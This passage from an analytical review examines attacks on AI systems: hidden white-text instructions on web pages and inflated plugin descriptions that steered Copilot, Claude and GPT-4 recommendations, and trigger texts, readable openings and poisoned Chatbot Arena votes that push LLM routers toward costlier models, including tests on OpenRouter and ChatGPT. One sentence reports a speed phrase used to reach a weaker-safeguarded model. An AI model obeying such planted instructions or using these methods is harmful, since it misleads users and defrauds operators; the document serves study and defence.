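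Defences have advanced as well. *RobustMask* (2025) randomly masks parts of the text to obtain certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee that attacks within a stated limit can't succeed. The guarantee doesn't depend on recognising any particular trigger, but it doesn't cover attacks beyond the limit.

### Persuading an AI to choose a product or tool

When an AI system reads web pages and recommends a product, a seller can try to influence the recommendation as well as the ranking. Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr tested this on commercial services in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (2024), so their evidence is more realistic than results from a laboratory ranker. They built 50 web pages for invented cameras, books and news sites. Some pages contained hidden instructions to recommend only that product, written in tiny white letters on a white background.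 Spammers hid keywords the same way in the 1990s.

Microsoft's Bing Copilot was 2.5 times as likely to recommend a camera with such instructions as a similar one without them. It had always recommended both before the attack, so the seller gained by making Copilot recommend the rival less often. When the invented cameras competed with real ones from brands such as Nikon, the instructions raised their recommendation rate from 34.0% to 59.4%, slightly above the real brands' 57.9%.

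In most of these tests, Nestaas and colleagues told the AI to look at their website, because their pages ranked too low for an ordinary search to find. A real seller would first have to get a page into the results by the usual methods. But the attack also worked in one ordinary search. The researchers added a footnote to their group's GitHub page claiming that the page was the only reliable source about the group. Copilot and Perplexity, another AI search service, then often left out the group's main website, which ranked first.

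The instructions could be on a page about an unrelated topic. One such page made Copilot cite only a chosen news site in at most 25% of attempts, while direct attacks succeeded in 95% to 100%. The page worked best when it was the last one the AI read, so a high rank was not always an advantage.

Nestaas and colleagues also tested how Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo chose between plugins, which are outside tools that a model can call. The models choose by reading descriptions written by the plugins' developers. Manipulated descriptions made a plugin up to 7.2 times as likely to be chosen as a comparable one, and in some cases raised its selection rate from zero to over 90%. Claiming to be the best source of news wasn't enough, but wildly exaggerated claims worked without any explicit instruction. A filter that looks only for instructions would miss such claims. Both models are more than two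 years old, so the rates don't describe current products.

The gains also depended on what competitors did. With four competing products, the sellers faced a prisoner's dilemma. Each did better by attacking, whatever the others did, but when they all attacked, the AI recommended all of them less often than if none had, and Claude 3 Opus often refused to recommend anything. Queries to a router don't compete for one top position, so the same trigger text could upgrade many of them.

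In 2026, researchers are studying the same competition under the name "generative engine optimisation", which means rewriting pages so that AI answers cite them more often. *AgenticGEO* (Yuan and Sun, 2026) reduces queries to the AI search engine by using a small surrogate model that predicts how the engine will respond to each rewrite and keeps learning during the search. *Beyond the Vacuum* (2026) cites findings by Puerto and colleagues that the gains shrink when several pages use the same rewriting strategy. Its method therefore chooses a combination of strategies for each page based on the competing pages. The method outperformed 15 single strategies and two automated systems on a standard benchmark and on a version in which some competitors had also optimised their pages.

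## Laboratory attacks on query routers

Attacks on query routers use much the same methods as the attacks on neural rankers, but they aim to cross a fixed threshold rather than to outrank competitors.

### Searching for text that raises the score

Shafran and colleagues looked for trigger text by trial and error. Let x be a query, c the trigger text, and c‖x the two joined together, with the trigger text in front. They began with ten copies of a meaningless token. At each step they picked one position at random, tried a batch of random replacements there, and kept the version with the highest score:

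c(new) = the candidate c with the largest S(c‖x).

The current text is always one of the candidates, so the score never falls. The search uses only the scores that S returns and doesn't need gradients, which show how a model's output responds to small changes in its input. An attacker would need access to the model's parameters to calculate gradients.

This method finds text for one query. To find text that works on any query, Shafran and colleagues left out x and maximised S(c) alone. On some routers, adding a real question after the trigger text often lowered the score below S(c), but the search had raised S(c) so far that S(c‖x) generally stayed above S(x), the score of the question alone. On the slowest of the four RouteLLM routers, a search took about half an hour on one graphics processor, and the attacker could then reuse the text without another search.

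The thresholds were set to send half of the queries to the strong model, but in the tests its share before the attack was between 43% and 81%. When the attacker had full access to the router's scores, the upgrade rate ranged from 73%, for the LLM scorer on the open-ended questions of MT-Bench, to 100%, for the BERT classifier on all three question sets. The rate was at least 90% for ten of the twelve combinations of router and question set, and no query moved down to the weak model.

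Some of these percentages describe very few queries. MT-Bench had only 72 usable questions, and similarity-weighted ranking already sent 81% of them to the strong model, so its 100% upgrade rate represents only about 14 questions moved by the trigger text. The results on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, are more informative because roughly half of the 100 questions in each test originally went to the weak model.

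### From one router to another

An attacker who can't see the target router's scores has to prepare the text on a surrogate router. The table shows the upgrade rates, in percent, that Shafran and colleagues measured on MMLU. The attacker had full access when the surrogate and the target were the same router. The last row comes from a separate test in which they chose ten tokens at random instead of searching for them.

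| Text prepared on | Similarity-weighted ranking | Matrix factorisation | BERT classifier | LLM scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity-weighted ranking | 90 | 66 | 44 | 81 |
| Matrix factorisation | 82 | 78 | 56 | 74 |
| BERT classifier | 64 | 16 | 100 | 80 |
| LLM scorer | 53 | 20 | 46 | 95 |
| Random tokens | 49 | 6 | 14 | 68 |

Transfer between routers was uneven and depended on direction. Text prepared on matrix factorisation moved 56% of the BERT classifier's weak-model queries, but text prepared on the BERT classifier moved only 16% of matrix factorisation's. The average over all pairs was 57% on MMLU, 73% on GSM8K and 70% over the three question sets. These averages are of limited use to an attacker, who wouldn't know in advance how well text prepared on their surrogate would transfer to the target.

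In the last column, text prepared on another router moved 74% to 81% of the LLM scorer's weak-model queries, but random tokens moved 68%, so the preparation added only 6 to 13 percentage points. On the BERT classifier it added at least 30 points, which is much better evidence that the attacker had learned something on one router that was useful on another.

The average transfer rate rose with the length of the trigger text, from 70% with 10 tokens to 81% with 20 and 84% with 50. With only five tokens, the search made no progress. Shafran and colleagues warn that very long trigger text might make the model's answers worse.

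They also generated separate text for each query. This worked nearly every time when they had full access to the router, but when they transferred the text to a different router, it sometimes did worse than the universal text. On MMLU, text generated using the BERT classifier moved only 13% of the queries that the matrix factorisation router had sent to the weak model. They suggest that the search had fitted the text too closely to the surrogate router.

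### Asking for the strong model

An attacker could also tell the router to treat the query as complex. Shafran and colleagues tried four wordings of this request, which mostly failed. With matrix factorisation, none of the four moved any query from the weak model to the strong one on any question set. On GSM8K, all four instead sent the weak model every query that would otherwise have gone to the strong one.

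One exception was a wording written by Google's Gemini, which moved 98% to 100% of the BERT classifier's weak-model queries. Another was similarity-weighted ranking on MT-Bench, where all four wordings moved every such query. Random tokens moved 97% of them, however, so the meaning of the request probably had little effect.

In the attacks on AI search, hidden instructions made Copilot recommend a product because its language model follows instructions when it writes an answer. These routers, by contrast, only turn text into a score, and they score an instruction like any other text. Even with the LLM scorer, which is built on a language model, instructions rerouted at most 55% of weak-model queries.

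### Whether the answers get better

A customer who tricks a router into choosing a better model gains nothing if the gibberish spoils the answer. In most of their tests, Shafran and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B as the strong model and a compressed version of Mixtral 8x7B as the weak one. On GSM8K, where the two models scored 57% and 33%, the attack raised accuracy from 44–50% to 63–67%, depending on the router. Better routing can't explain the whole rise, because the attacked system outscored the strong model used alone. With samples of only 100 questions, chance could account for that gap.

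The attack made little difference to accuracy on MMLU because the strong model scored 66%, only slightly above the weak model's 64%. In a smaller test with GPT-4 as the strong model, the attack raised accuracy on GSM8K from 62–68% to 85–90%. The models occasionally remarked on the attack's jumbled characters before answering, and very rarely refused to answer.

### Trigger text that reads like ordinary prose

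Lin, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Life-Cycle Routing Vulnerabilities of LLM Router*, tested two further attacks. The first needs the target's parameters. Given M simple questions q₁ to q_M, it looks for the text t that maximises

(1/M) · Σ 1[R(t‖qᵢ) = strong model],

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. In other words, it maximises the share of simple questions that reach the strong model, using gradients to choose the tokens. On the LLM scorer the share reached 76.5%, according to the table of results, although the introduction to the paper gives 72.77% as the highest rate.

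The second attack produces readable text. Lin and colleagues ran several routers on their own machines and gave each query a combined score,

Pᵢ = Σ θⱼ · pᵢⱼ,

where pᵢⱼ is router j's estimate that the strong model would win on query i, and θⱼ is a weight based on that router's accuracy. High-scoring queries tended to be long and to announce a task in formal language. Lin and colleagues had GPT-4o extract a general opening from these queries, with no content of its own, and put it in front of simple questions. The share that then went to the strong model was 30% for similarity-weighted ranking, 37% for matrix factorisation and 69% for the LLM scorer.

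Lin and colleagues counted every question labelled simple that ended up at the strong model, including any that would have gone there without the added text, so none of these figures is an upgrade rate. If a fifth of the simple questions would have gone there anyway, the 30% for similarity-weighted ranking would correspond to an upgrade rate of only about 13%.

Lin and colleagues also attacked the training data, since anyone can vote on Chatbot Arena. In their simulation, the attacker added a nonsense phrase to 10% of the simple training queries and labelled those queries as wins for the strong model. After training, adding the phrase to test queries sent 86% of them to the strong model under matrix factorisation and 98% under the LLM scorer. On queries without the phrase, the routers worked almost as well as before, with accuracy falling by 0.2% for matrix factorisation and 4.8% for the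 LLM scorer.

This attack resembles link spam more than content spam, because it corrupts other people's judgements, which the score relies on. It would probably take far more effort than adding text to a query, since an attacker would need a great many votes on a busy site. It almost always failed against similarity-weighted ranking, with success rates of 0% for a short phrase and 1.3% for a long one.

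### Measuring the attacks again

Zhang and colleagues repeated both teams' attacks on the same four routers. They reported true upgrade rates from a baseline in which 50% of queries went to the strong model. The table shows their GSM8K results, averaged over ten trigger texts per attack, beside the original figures for the readable text.

| Router | Search on the target's own scores | Readable text | Readable text, as first reported by Lin and colleagues |
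|---|---|---|---|
| BERT classifier | 98.6% | 90.4% | not tested |
| Matrix factorisation | 99.2% | 62.8% | 37.4% |
| Similarity-weighted ranking | 89.6% | 79.4% | 30.2% |
| LLM scorer | 85.8% | 41.0% | 68.8% |

The search by Shafran and colleagues still worked well in the new measurements. The results for readable text changed completely, and the three routers that both teams tested ranked in the opposite order of robustness. Lin and colleagues had concluded that routers without trained parameters, such as similarity-weighted ranking, were the most robust, and that those based on deep neural networks, such as the LLM scorer, were the weakest. The new measurements don't support that as a general rule. The two teams used different questions, thresholds and measures, any of which could have changed the order.

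The readable text also only loosely qualifies as a black-box attack. Following the original procedure, Zhang and colleagues used scores from the four target routers to choose the high-scoring queries that GPT-4o imitated, although the attacker did no further search on the target.

The introduction to *RerouteGuard* says that attacks on the LLM scorer had a 100% success rate on nearly all question sets, but the results table gives 85.8% as the highest rate on GSM8K. The table is more credible because it also shows the strong model's share of queries rising from 50% to 92.9%, which is the increase expected if 85.8% of the weak model's queries moved to the strong model.

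The experiment also shows that a router's robustness depends on how far its scores are from the threshold, as well as on how far an attacker can move them. On matrix factorisation, the search raised the estimated chance of a strong-model win by an average of 87 percentage points. On similarity-weighted ranking, it raised the estimate by only 1.6 points but still moved nine out of ten weak-model queries to the strong model, because that router's scores lie so close together that a tiny rise takes most queries over the threshold.

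Transfer between routers also varied with the questions. On GSM8K, text that Zhang and colleagues prepared on any of the other routers rerouted more than 86% of the queries that the BERT classifier would have sent to the weak model. The LLM scorer was the hardest target for text from matrix factorisation and similarity-weighted ranking. On MMLU, however, Shafran and colleagues found that the LLM scorer was the easiest target. A claim that one router is safer than another therefore needs to specify the kind of question.

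Both teams also tried to push queries towards the weak model. This worked on some routers, but generally less well than pushing them towards the strong one.

### Why surface cues sway a router

A router has no direct measure of difficulty. It learned which wordings tend to accompany questions that the strong model answers better, so gibberish and formal openings can raise a score. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin, 2026) tested how well such cues track difficulty by collecting questions that a weak model could answer as well as a strong one. Some only required multiplying 61 by 18 or sorting three numbers in a given programming language.

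The RouteLLM routers sent nearly all of these easy questions to the strong model. Matrix factorisation sent it 100% of the simple arithmetic, the simple programming tasks and a set of translation requests. In the same order, the BERT classifier sent 98%, 100% and 94%, and the LLM scorer sent 100%, 92% and 98%. Yet matrix factorisation sent the strong model only 20% of MT-Bench's writing tasks. The routers seemed to route questions by type rather than by difficulty.

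Kassem and colleagues then took queries about writing, science and role-play that had gone to the weak model and added words associated with mathematics or programming. This changed 98% of the routing decisions on average, whereas plain requests for special treatment had mostly failed. They didn't report whether the added words made the answers worse, which would matter to a customer but not to someone who only wanted to run up the bill.

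This is very close to keyword stuffing. It also resembles the case of the description tag, which outsiders could mistake for a ranking signal when it was a sign of a careful author, except that here the error is in the router itself. If the router has learned to associate mathematical words with hard questions, adding those words raises a question's score without making the question harder.

The percentages for easy questions depend heavily on the threshold. Kassem and colleagues mostly used the default, but when they raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8, the share of MT-Bench's mathematics questions that went to the strong model fell from 100% to zero. The higher threshold also sent more queries in other categories, such as role-play, to the weak model. An operator could raise the threshold to stop wasting the strong model on simple sums, but harder sums would go to the weak model too, because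 changing the threshold doesn't correct a score that ranks questions in the wrong order.

Zhang and colleagues looked for an explanation inside the LLM scorer. They took 1,129 queries that scored low and 1,156 that scored high, added trigger text, and compared the router's internal representations with and without it. Queries with trigger text formed a tight cluster, far from ordinary simple queries and closer to complex ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the router interprets the altered queries as complex. They may be right, but the router calculates its score from these representations, so any text that earns a high score would probably end up near other high-scoring queries. The tight cluster is more interesting for defenders, because it suggests that altered queries have something in common besides their scores.

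### Learning from 120 decisions

The attacks so far either used the target router's scores or did not use its responses. Someone who calls a commercial router can often see which model answered but not the score. *Route to Rome Attack* (Tang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack for this situation, in which they trained a surrogate on 120 observed decisions by the target router.

A surrogate with many adjustable parameters can't learn much from 120 examples. Tang and colleagues therefore started with up to five existing open-source routers and learned how to combine their outputs, along with a small new router that could pick up whatever the others missed. For a query q, the surrogate's estimated probabilities for the target's models are

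ŷ = softmax(α₀z₀ + α₁z₁ + … + α_K z_K),

where z₀ is the new router's list of scores, z₁ to z_K are the scores of the K existing routers after conversion to the target's list of models, and the weights α are at least zero and add up to 1. The softmax function turns any list of scores into probabilities. Training adjusts the weights, the conversion and the new router until ŷ matches the 120 observed choices as closely as possible. If the target was one of the five open routers, Tang and colleagues removed it from the surrogate first.

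The new router begins with E(q), a list of 384 numbers that a small language model produces from the query, and computes

z₀ = E(q) · W₁ · W₂.

W₁ has 384 rows and 16 columns, and W₂ has 16 rows and one column for each model the target can choose. Tang and colleagues split the calculation into two tables to reduce the number of parameters. For N models, a single table would need 384N parameters, while the two tables need 16(384 + N). With 100 models, the split cuts the number from 38,400 to 7,744. But it saves parameters only if the target has at least 17 models. For a RouteLLM router, which has two, it raises the number from 768 to 6,176, so a reduction in parameters can't explain why the attack worked on those routers.

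Once they had the surrogate, Tang and colleagues looked for a suffix t, which goes after the query, that maximised the surrogate's average probability of choosing a strong model:

average over q of Σ p(M | q‖t), summed over all strong models M.

Tang and colleagues used the surrogate's gradients to help choose which tokens to replace. The surrogate combines several routers, and one with large gradients could dominate the search, so they rescaled each router's gradients to run from 0 to 1. They added training queries one at a time, each only after the suffix worked on all the earlier ones. During this stage, they sent no further queries to the target.

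### Results by router

Tang and colleagues tested the suffixes on questions from the three sets they had used in training and from three new sets. Their formula defines "attack success rate" as the share of all queries that go to a strong model. An appendix describes it as the share that changes from weak to strong, but that can't be right, since they also report rates for unaltered queries, such as 100% for GraphRouter on GSM8K.

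A minimum upgrade rate can be worked out from these figures by adding downgrades to the earlier formula for the strong-model share. If u is the upgrade rate and d the share of strong-model queries that the suffix moves down, the share changes from s to

s′ = s + (1 − s) · u − s · d.

The paper doesn't give d, but it can't be negative, so

u ≥ (s′ − s)/(1 − s).

For the BERT classifier, the strong-model share rose from 0.40 to 0.89, so the upgrade rate was at least 0.49/0.60, or 82%. For P2L, which predicts a separate ranking of models for each prompt, the share rose from 0.67 to 0.74, so the upgrade rate was at least 21%. The next table applies the same calculation to all seven open routers, using shares averaged over the six question sets. It also includes Tang and colleagues' runs of the earlier attacks.

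| Target router | No added text | Search by Shafran and colleagues | Readable text by Lin and colleagues | Suffix by Tang and colleagues | Minimum upgrade rate of that suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT classifier | 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.89 | 82% |
| Matrix factorisation | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 89% |
| Similarity-weighted ranking | 0.24 | not reported | 0.64 | 0.77 | 70% |
| LLM scorer | 0.62 | not reported | 0.80 | 0.81 | 50% |
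| GraphRouter | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 64% |
| RouterDC | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 79% |
| P2L | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 21% |

The true upgrade rates may be higher. On P2L, the text from the older search lowered the strong-model share from 0.67 to 0.59, so added text can move queries to the weak model as well as to the strong one. If the new suffix moved queries in both directions, it upgraded more than 21% of the weak-model queries.

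The older search, by Shafran and colleagues, uses only scores, and they tested it by transfer to routers whose scores the attacker never saw. Tang and colleagues wrongly write that it relies on gradients or on knowing the target's design, which would make it impractical against a hidden router. Elsewhere, they correctly call it a hill-climbing attack. For the comparison in the table, Tang and colleagues prepared the older attack's text on similarity-weighted ranking and transferred it to the other routers.

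The comparison also gives the new method some advantages. Tang and colleagues allowed triggers of up to 30 tokens, while Shafran and colleagues normally used ten and found that 20 transferred better. Tang and colleagues also put every trigger at the end of the query. Shafran and colleagues designed theirs for the beginning, although position usually made little difference in their own tests.

The older text does help show how much the 120 decisions contributed to the attack. It came from a RouteLLM router, and without any information about the target it upgraded at least 62% of the BERT classifier's weak-model queries and at least 73% of matrix factorisation's. It did not work on GraphRouter or P2L. This pattern would be expected if transfer between the RouteLLM designs depended partly on their shared training data, but RouterDC does not fit it, because the same text upgraded at least 54%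 of its weak-model queries. Observing the target mattered most for GraphRouter, where the new suffix upgraded at least 64% of weak-model queries and neither of the older attacks in the table raised the strong-model share.

The observations do not seem to have helped against P2L. Tang and colleagues also tried a stock phrase that asks a model to reason in steps, and it too raised P2L's strong-model share to 0.74. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the new suffix raised that share only from 0.16 to 0.18. On the LLM scorer, the new suffix beat the readable text by only one percentage point.

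Sending more queries to strong models doesn't always raise the operator's bill. Tang and colleagues divided each router's models into strong and weak ones using public leaderboards, size and price. RouterDC's strong and weak models all have seven or eight billion parameters, so moving queries between them may cost the operator little. GraphRouter's strong group includes Mixtral 8x7B, which is the weak model for the RouteLLM routers. The RouteLLM results are a better guide to possible financial damage because their strong model is GPT-4.

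The suffixes didn't noticeably harm the answers. When Tang and colleagues sent 30 mathematics questions directly to GPT-4, adding a suffix left its accuracy unchanged in one test and raised it from 81.6% to 87.8% in another. With so few questions, they could easily have missed a small decline.

### Which parts of the attack matter

Tang and colleagues also removed parts of their method to see how much each contributed. The table shows the average share of queries sent to the strong model on the three question sets they had used for training. The first column, which is not part of this test, averages their main results for unaltered queries.

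| Target router | No added text | Full method | Without the small new router | Without rescaled gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RouterDC | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| LLM scorer | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Matrix factorisation | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Similarity-weighted ranking | 0.26 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.63 |

The suffix had no effect on the matrix factorisation router unless the gradients were rescaled. Using the existing routers alone was enough for a substantial attack on all three RouteLLM designs, and adding the small new router made the attack stronger.

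The RouterDC results are harder to interpret. Removing either part left the strong-model share far below its level with no suffix, so the weakened attack appears to have pushed queries away from the strong model. The ablation may instead have used a different sample of questions. The full method's figures also differ somewhat between experiments. For similarity-weighted ranking, the average on the same three sets was 0.81 in the ablation and 0.73 in the main experiment. The ablations are good evidence that both parts help, but not of how much.

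Observing more decisions helped the attack up to a point. Against the BERT classifier, the strong-model share rose from 0.58 with 80 decisions to 0.87 with 120. For most routers, going from 120 to 150 made little further difference. Surrogates that agreed more often with the target also produced better suffixes, which is expected if the attack works by imitation.

Lowd and Meek's search for a way past a spam filter took thousands of queries, but it started with almost no knowledge of the filter, while Tang and colleagues started with several working routers and only had to learn how the target differed from them. Published routers thus make unpublished ones easier to attack. (Tang and colleagues also tried their suffixes on two commercial services.)

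Each suffix is specific to the router it targets, so an operator may make the suffix useless by replacing the router. The attacker then needs about 120 more routing decisions to build a new one, and can collect them as fast as the service responds.

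## Tests of commercial routers and evidence of manipulation in use

Companies keep the training data, scoring rules and thresholds of commercial routers private, so these routers are a better test than open ones of whether outsiders can manipulate a rule they can't see. Shafran and colleagues tested several services in late 2024, and Tang and colleagues reported tests of OpenRouter and ChatGPT in April 2026. The results describe the services as they were when tested. OpenRouter has since replaced its router, and OpenAI has withdrawn the version of ChatGPT that Tang and colleagues tested.

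### Three services in late 2024

Shafran's team added 40 trigger texts, ten from each of the four RouteLLM routers, to the start of the 72 MT-Bench questions without adapting the texts to the new targets. The ranges in the table cover the averages for the four groups of texts.

| Service and strong model | Strong-model share before | Upgrade rate | Cost of the 72 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unify, GPT-4o | 49% | 79% to 91% | from $0.13 to about $0.22 |
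| NotDiamond, GPT-4o | 82% | 15% to 21% | not reported |
| NotDiamond, o1-mini | 54% | 13% to 16% | not reported |
| OpenRouter, GPT-4o | 4% | 100% for nine texts, 0% for the other 31 | from $0.03 to $0.25 with the nine texts |

Unify let customers choose the models and set weights for quality, speed and cost. Shafran and colleagues adjusted these weights so that about half of the questions went to GPT-4o and the rest to the much cheaper Mixtral 8x7B. The trigger texts then raised the bill by a factor of 1.7. The bill could hardly have more than doubled, because GPT-4o was already answering about half of the questions.

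Unify had trained its quality predictor on several public collections of prompts, with a language model judging the answers. RouteLLM's routers learned mostly from human votes, so shared training data is less likely to explain this transfer than the transfer between RouteLLM designs. But the texts from all four routers worked about equally well, and the researchers reported no comparison with random tokens, so almost any odd text might have worked on Unify.

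NotDiamond already sent 82% of the questions to GPT-4o, leaving only 13 to upgrade. An upgrade rate of 21% is fewer than three questions. The texts also moved 1% to 3% of the strong model's questions to the weaker model, so the strong model's share rose by at most about three percentage points. With o1-mini as the strong model, the share rose by about three to six points. Shafran and colleagues concluded that the attack still worked but that NotDiamond was more robust than Unify. Adding any text at all could also produce changes this small.

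They tried several other pairs of models on NotDiamond, and again about 80% of questions went to the stronger model. *RouterArena* (2025), a comparison of routers, placed NotDiamond twelfth because it often chose expensive models. A router like this leaves attackers little to gain, but it also saves its customers less money. NotDiamond made testing easy by offering a tool that returned the routing decision for a query without generating or charging for an answer.

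OpenRouter chose among Llama 3 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Nine of the 40 texts sent every question to GPT-4o, and the other 31 changed nothing. Someone who tried the texts in random order would have needed about four attempts on average to find one that worked. OpenRouter disclosed only in its documentation that the choice depended on a query's "size, subject, and complexity", and Shafran and colleagues could not explain why only some of the texts worked.

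The successful texts multiplied the cost by more than 8 on OpenRouter, compared with 1.7 on Unify. Most of that difference is because OpenRouter initially sent only 4% of the questions to GPT-4o.

The team also tried a fourth service, Martian, but left it out of the results. In November 2024, Martian seemed to ignore the customer's list of models and send every query to the same one. The team reported this to the company as a likely bug.

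### OpenRouter in 2026

Tang and colleagues tailored their suffix to OpenRouter, using a surrogate they had trained on 120 of its routing decisions. They counted GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and some newer versions as strong models, and models such as Llama 3.1 8B as weak. The table gives the share of queries that went to a strong model. MT-Bench-101 is a different set of questions from the MT-Bench used in 2024.

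| Question set | No added text | "Let's think step by step" | Text from the older search | Suffix made for OpenRouter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.89 |
| GSM8K | 0.37 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| MT-Bench-101 | 0.32 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| SimpleQA | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| ArenaHard | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| RouterArena | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.93 |
| Average | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.74 |

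The rise in the average from 0.27 to 0.74 means an upgrade rate of at least 64%. The older text, which Tang and colleagues prepared without looking at OpenRouter's decisions, raised the average only to 0.44. Observing those decisions therefore helped, but on GSM8K and MT-Bench-101 a stock phrase that anyone could type did almost as well as the suffix. The suffix had a clear advantage on MMLU, SimpleQA and RouterArena.

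ArenaHard consists of difficult requests from real users, so it may resemble a commercial router's traffic more closely than exam questions do. The suffix raised the share of these requests sent to the strong model by four percentage points, but the standard deviation over three runs was 15 points, so the increase is not evidence of an effect.

The figures without added text also vary widely between runs. On GSM8K, the mean share of questions sent to a strong model was 0.37, with a standard deviation of 0.53. With three runs, a spread that large is possible only if nearly every question went to a strong model in one run and very few did in the other two. An attack could hardly have raised the share in that one run. MT-Bench-101 shows a similar pattern, with a mean of 0.32 and a standard deviation of 0.46. OpenRouter may have changed something between the runs, but the paper doesn't explain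 the difference.

The suffix raised the average cost per token by a factor of 2.7 on MMLU and 2.9 on RouterArena. The operator's bill also depends on the length of the answers. On RouterArena the average answer grew from 356 to 740 tokens, so the cost per question must have risen about sixfold if answers made up most of the tokens. On SimpleQA the average answer shrank by half, which would have offset part of any increase in the cost per token.

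Tang and colleagues paid $0.98 for the 120 decisions. Finding the suffix may have cost more. Each step of the search took about 31.5 seconds on one graphics processor, and they allowed up to 3,000 steps, or about 26 hours, though most searches ended much earlier. At an assumed rental price of 50 cents an hour, a full 26-hour search would cost about $13.

These tests probably measured OpenRouter's older router, which was built on NotDiamond's technology. The set of models available to the router also changes. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) listed the models available to OpenRouter's automatic router on 1 December 2025 and warned that the list might change.

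### GPT-5's automatic mode

Tang and colleagues had no record of the router's decisions in ChatGPT, so they tried to infer from the answers whether GPT-5 had used its fast model or its slower "Thinking" model. They asked 50 questions in GPT-5's Auto mode, with and without the suffix made for OpenRouter. They used temporary chats so that earlier conversations would not affect the answers.

A language model compared the two answers to each question and chose the answer to the version with the suffix in 32 of 50 cases (64%). If the suffix made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still occur about one time in fifteen.

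The suffix itself might also have changed the answers in ways the judge preferred. Tang and colleagues checked that suffixes didn't harm GPT-4's answers, but this doesn't rule out that explanation, because the check didn't include the suffix or the model used in the ChatGPT test. The example suffix printed for OpenRouter includes the words "decipher this poem", run together, which could easily influence an answer.

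Their other method was a classifier that had learned to tell the two models apart by their words and short phrases. It gave an average score of 0.23 to answers from the fast model and 0.87 to answers from the Thinking model. In Auto mode, the average was 0.41 without the suffix and 0.69 with it. If answers in Auto mode are simply a mixture of the two kinds, the share from the Thinking model is

(score − 0.23)/(0.87 − 0.23),

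which rises from 28% to 72%. This would be a large effect, but the calculation assumes that the suffix doesn't change how the fast model writes. Adding the suffix while ChatGPT was locked to the fast model would have tested that assumption, and the paper reports no such test.

The best evidence comes from one question about the pressure of carbon dioxide. ChatGPT answered it immediately without the suffix, but with the suffix it displayed 51 seconds of thinking and gave a different answer, which Tang and colleagues describe as correct. The displayed thinking time is much more direct evidence than a judge's preference or a writing style, but they report it for only this question.

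When OpenAI added manual modes to GPT-5, The Decoder reported that users could now see which model had written an answer by hovering over the Regenerate button. If this still worked during the tests, the researchers could also have counted upgrades this way. The experiment makes it plausible that the suffix triggered more thinking on some questions, but it doesn't give a reliable upgrade rate.

GPT-5 users also had a much simpler way to get more thinking, which was to ask for it. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* says the router took account of explicit requests such as "think hard about this". The ChatGPT test did not compare the suffix with such a request, so it does not show whether users needed the suffix.

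### OpenAI's retreat from automatic selection

On 11 December 2025, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) announced the end of automatic switching between models for people on the free plan and the cheap Go plan. They would get the fast model by default but could still choose the Thinking model. OpenAI said this was "to maximize choice". The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* connected the decision to users' preference for fast answers. Neither source mentions manipulation.

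OpenAI retired the models in the ChatGPT test, GPT-5 Instant and GPT-5 Thinking, soon afterwards. Its *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* dates the retirement to 13 February 2026, two months before the paper on the attack appeared.

Paying customers kept the option of automatic switching for longer. In June, Plus and Pro users could still choose whether Instant, the fast mode, would switch to a higher thinking level when a question seemed to need it. In August, OpenAI gave them a slider for the amount of thinking. By autumn, they could no longer use the automatic setting on the web.

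These changes removed most of the reason to trick the router. A Plus user who wants more thinking can now move the slider. Free and Go users have a Think button, but OpenAI says the button runs GPT-5.6 Luna, the same small model that answers their other questions, so pressing it doesn't get them a more expensive model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits* warns that automatic thinking may use up a business user's own allowance, so an employee who tricked the system into thinking more could run out sooner.

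### Features, abuse and missing incidents

Many people have presumably typed "think hard" into ChatGPT, but this isn't evidence of manipulation, because OpenAI designed GPT-5's router to respond to such requests and said so publicly. Using hidden or meaningless text to get a model that the operator had decided not to provide at that price would be abuse. People who still type "think hard" on the Plus and Pro plans, where it no longer causes a switch, are probably following old advice.

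Zhang and colleagues cite a real-world example, which they say came from the news. Someone put a short phrase asking for speed in front of a harmful request so that GPT-5 would use a faster model with weaker safeguards. This is clearly abuse, but the aim was to reach the cheap model rather than the expensive one, so it would have lowered OpenAI's computing bill. A single example also doesn't show how often people tried this.

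Resale is another possible abuse. OpenAI forbids Enterprise customers from reselling access, sharing their login details or using ChatGPT to power other companies' services. The ban shows that OpenAI considers resale a risk, but OpenAI doesn't mention trigger text in it. A reseller whose account offers a choice of models can select the best one without fooling a router.

None of these sources reports a confirmed campaign to push real queries to stronger models. Shafran and colleagues, Tang and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues ran their own attacks, and Elbakoury and colleagues say only that a paying customer "may probe" a router to get better answers for the price of a small model. So the claim that manipulation will become common has no direct support yet. The most convincing evidence would be operators' logs in which the same odd text appears beside unrelated questions from many accounts.

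### Who could gain, and how much

If an application charges X per query and the strong model costs Y when bought directly, a customer who tricks the router into using the strong model gains at most Y − X per query from the better answer, because they could have bought the same answer for Y. A customer who values the answer at less than Y gains less.

The attack also has to work often enough. Suppose trigger text reaches the strong model with probability p, and the customer buys the answer directly whenever it fails. The average cost is X + (1 − p)Y, so the average saving is

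Y − [X + (1 − p)Y] = pY − X.

With p at 0.74, the average for OpenRouter in 2026, the customer saves money only if the application charges less than 74% of the strong model's price and the customer can tell which model answered. A share s of the queries would have gone to the strong model without the trigger text, so the text itself contributes only (p − s)Y to the saving, or 0.47Y here.

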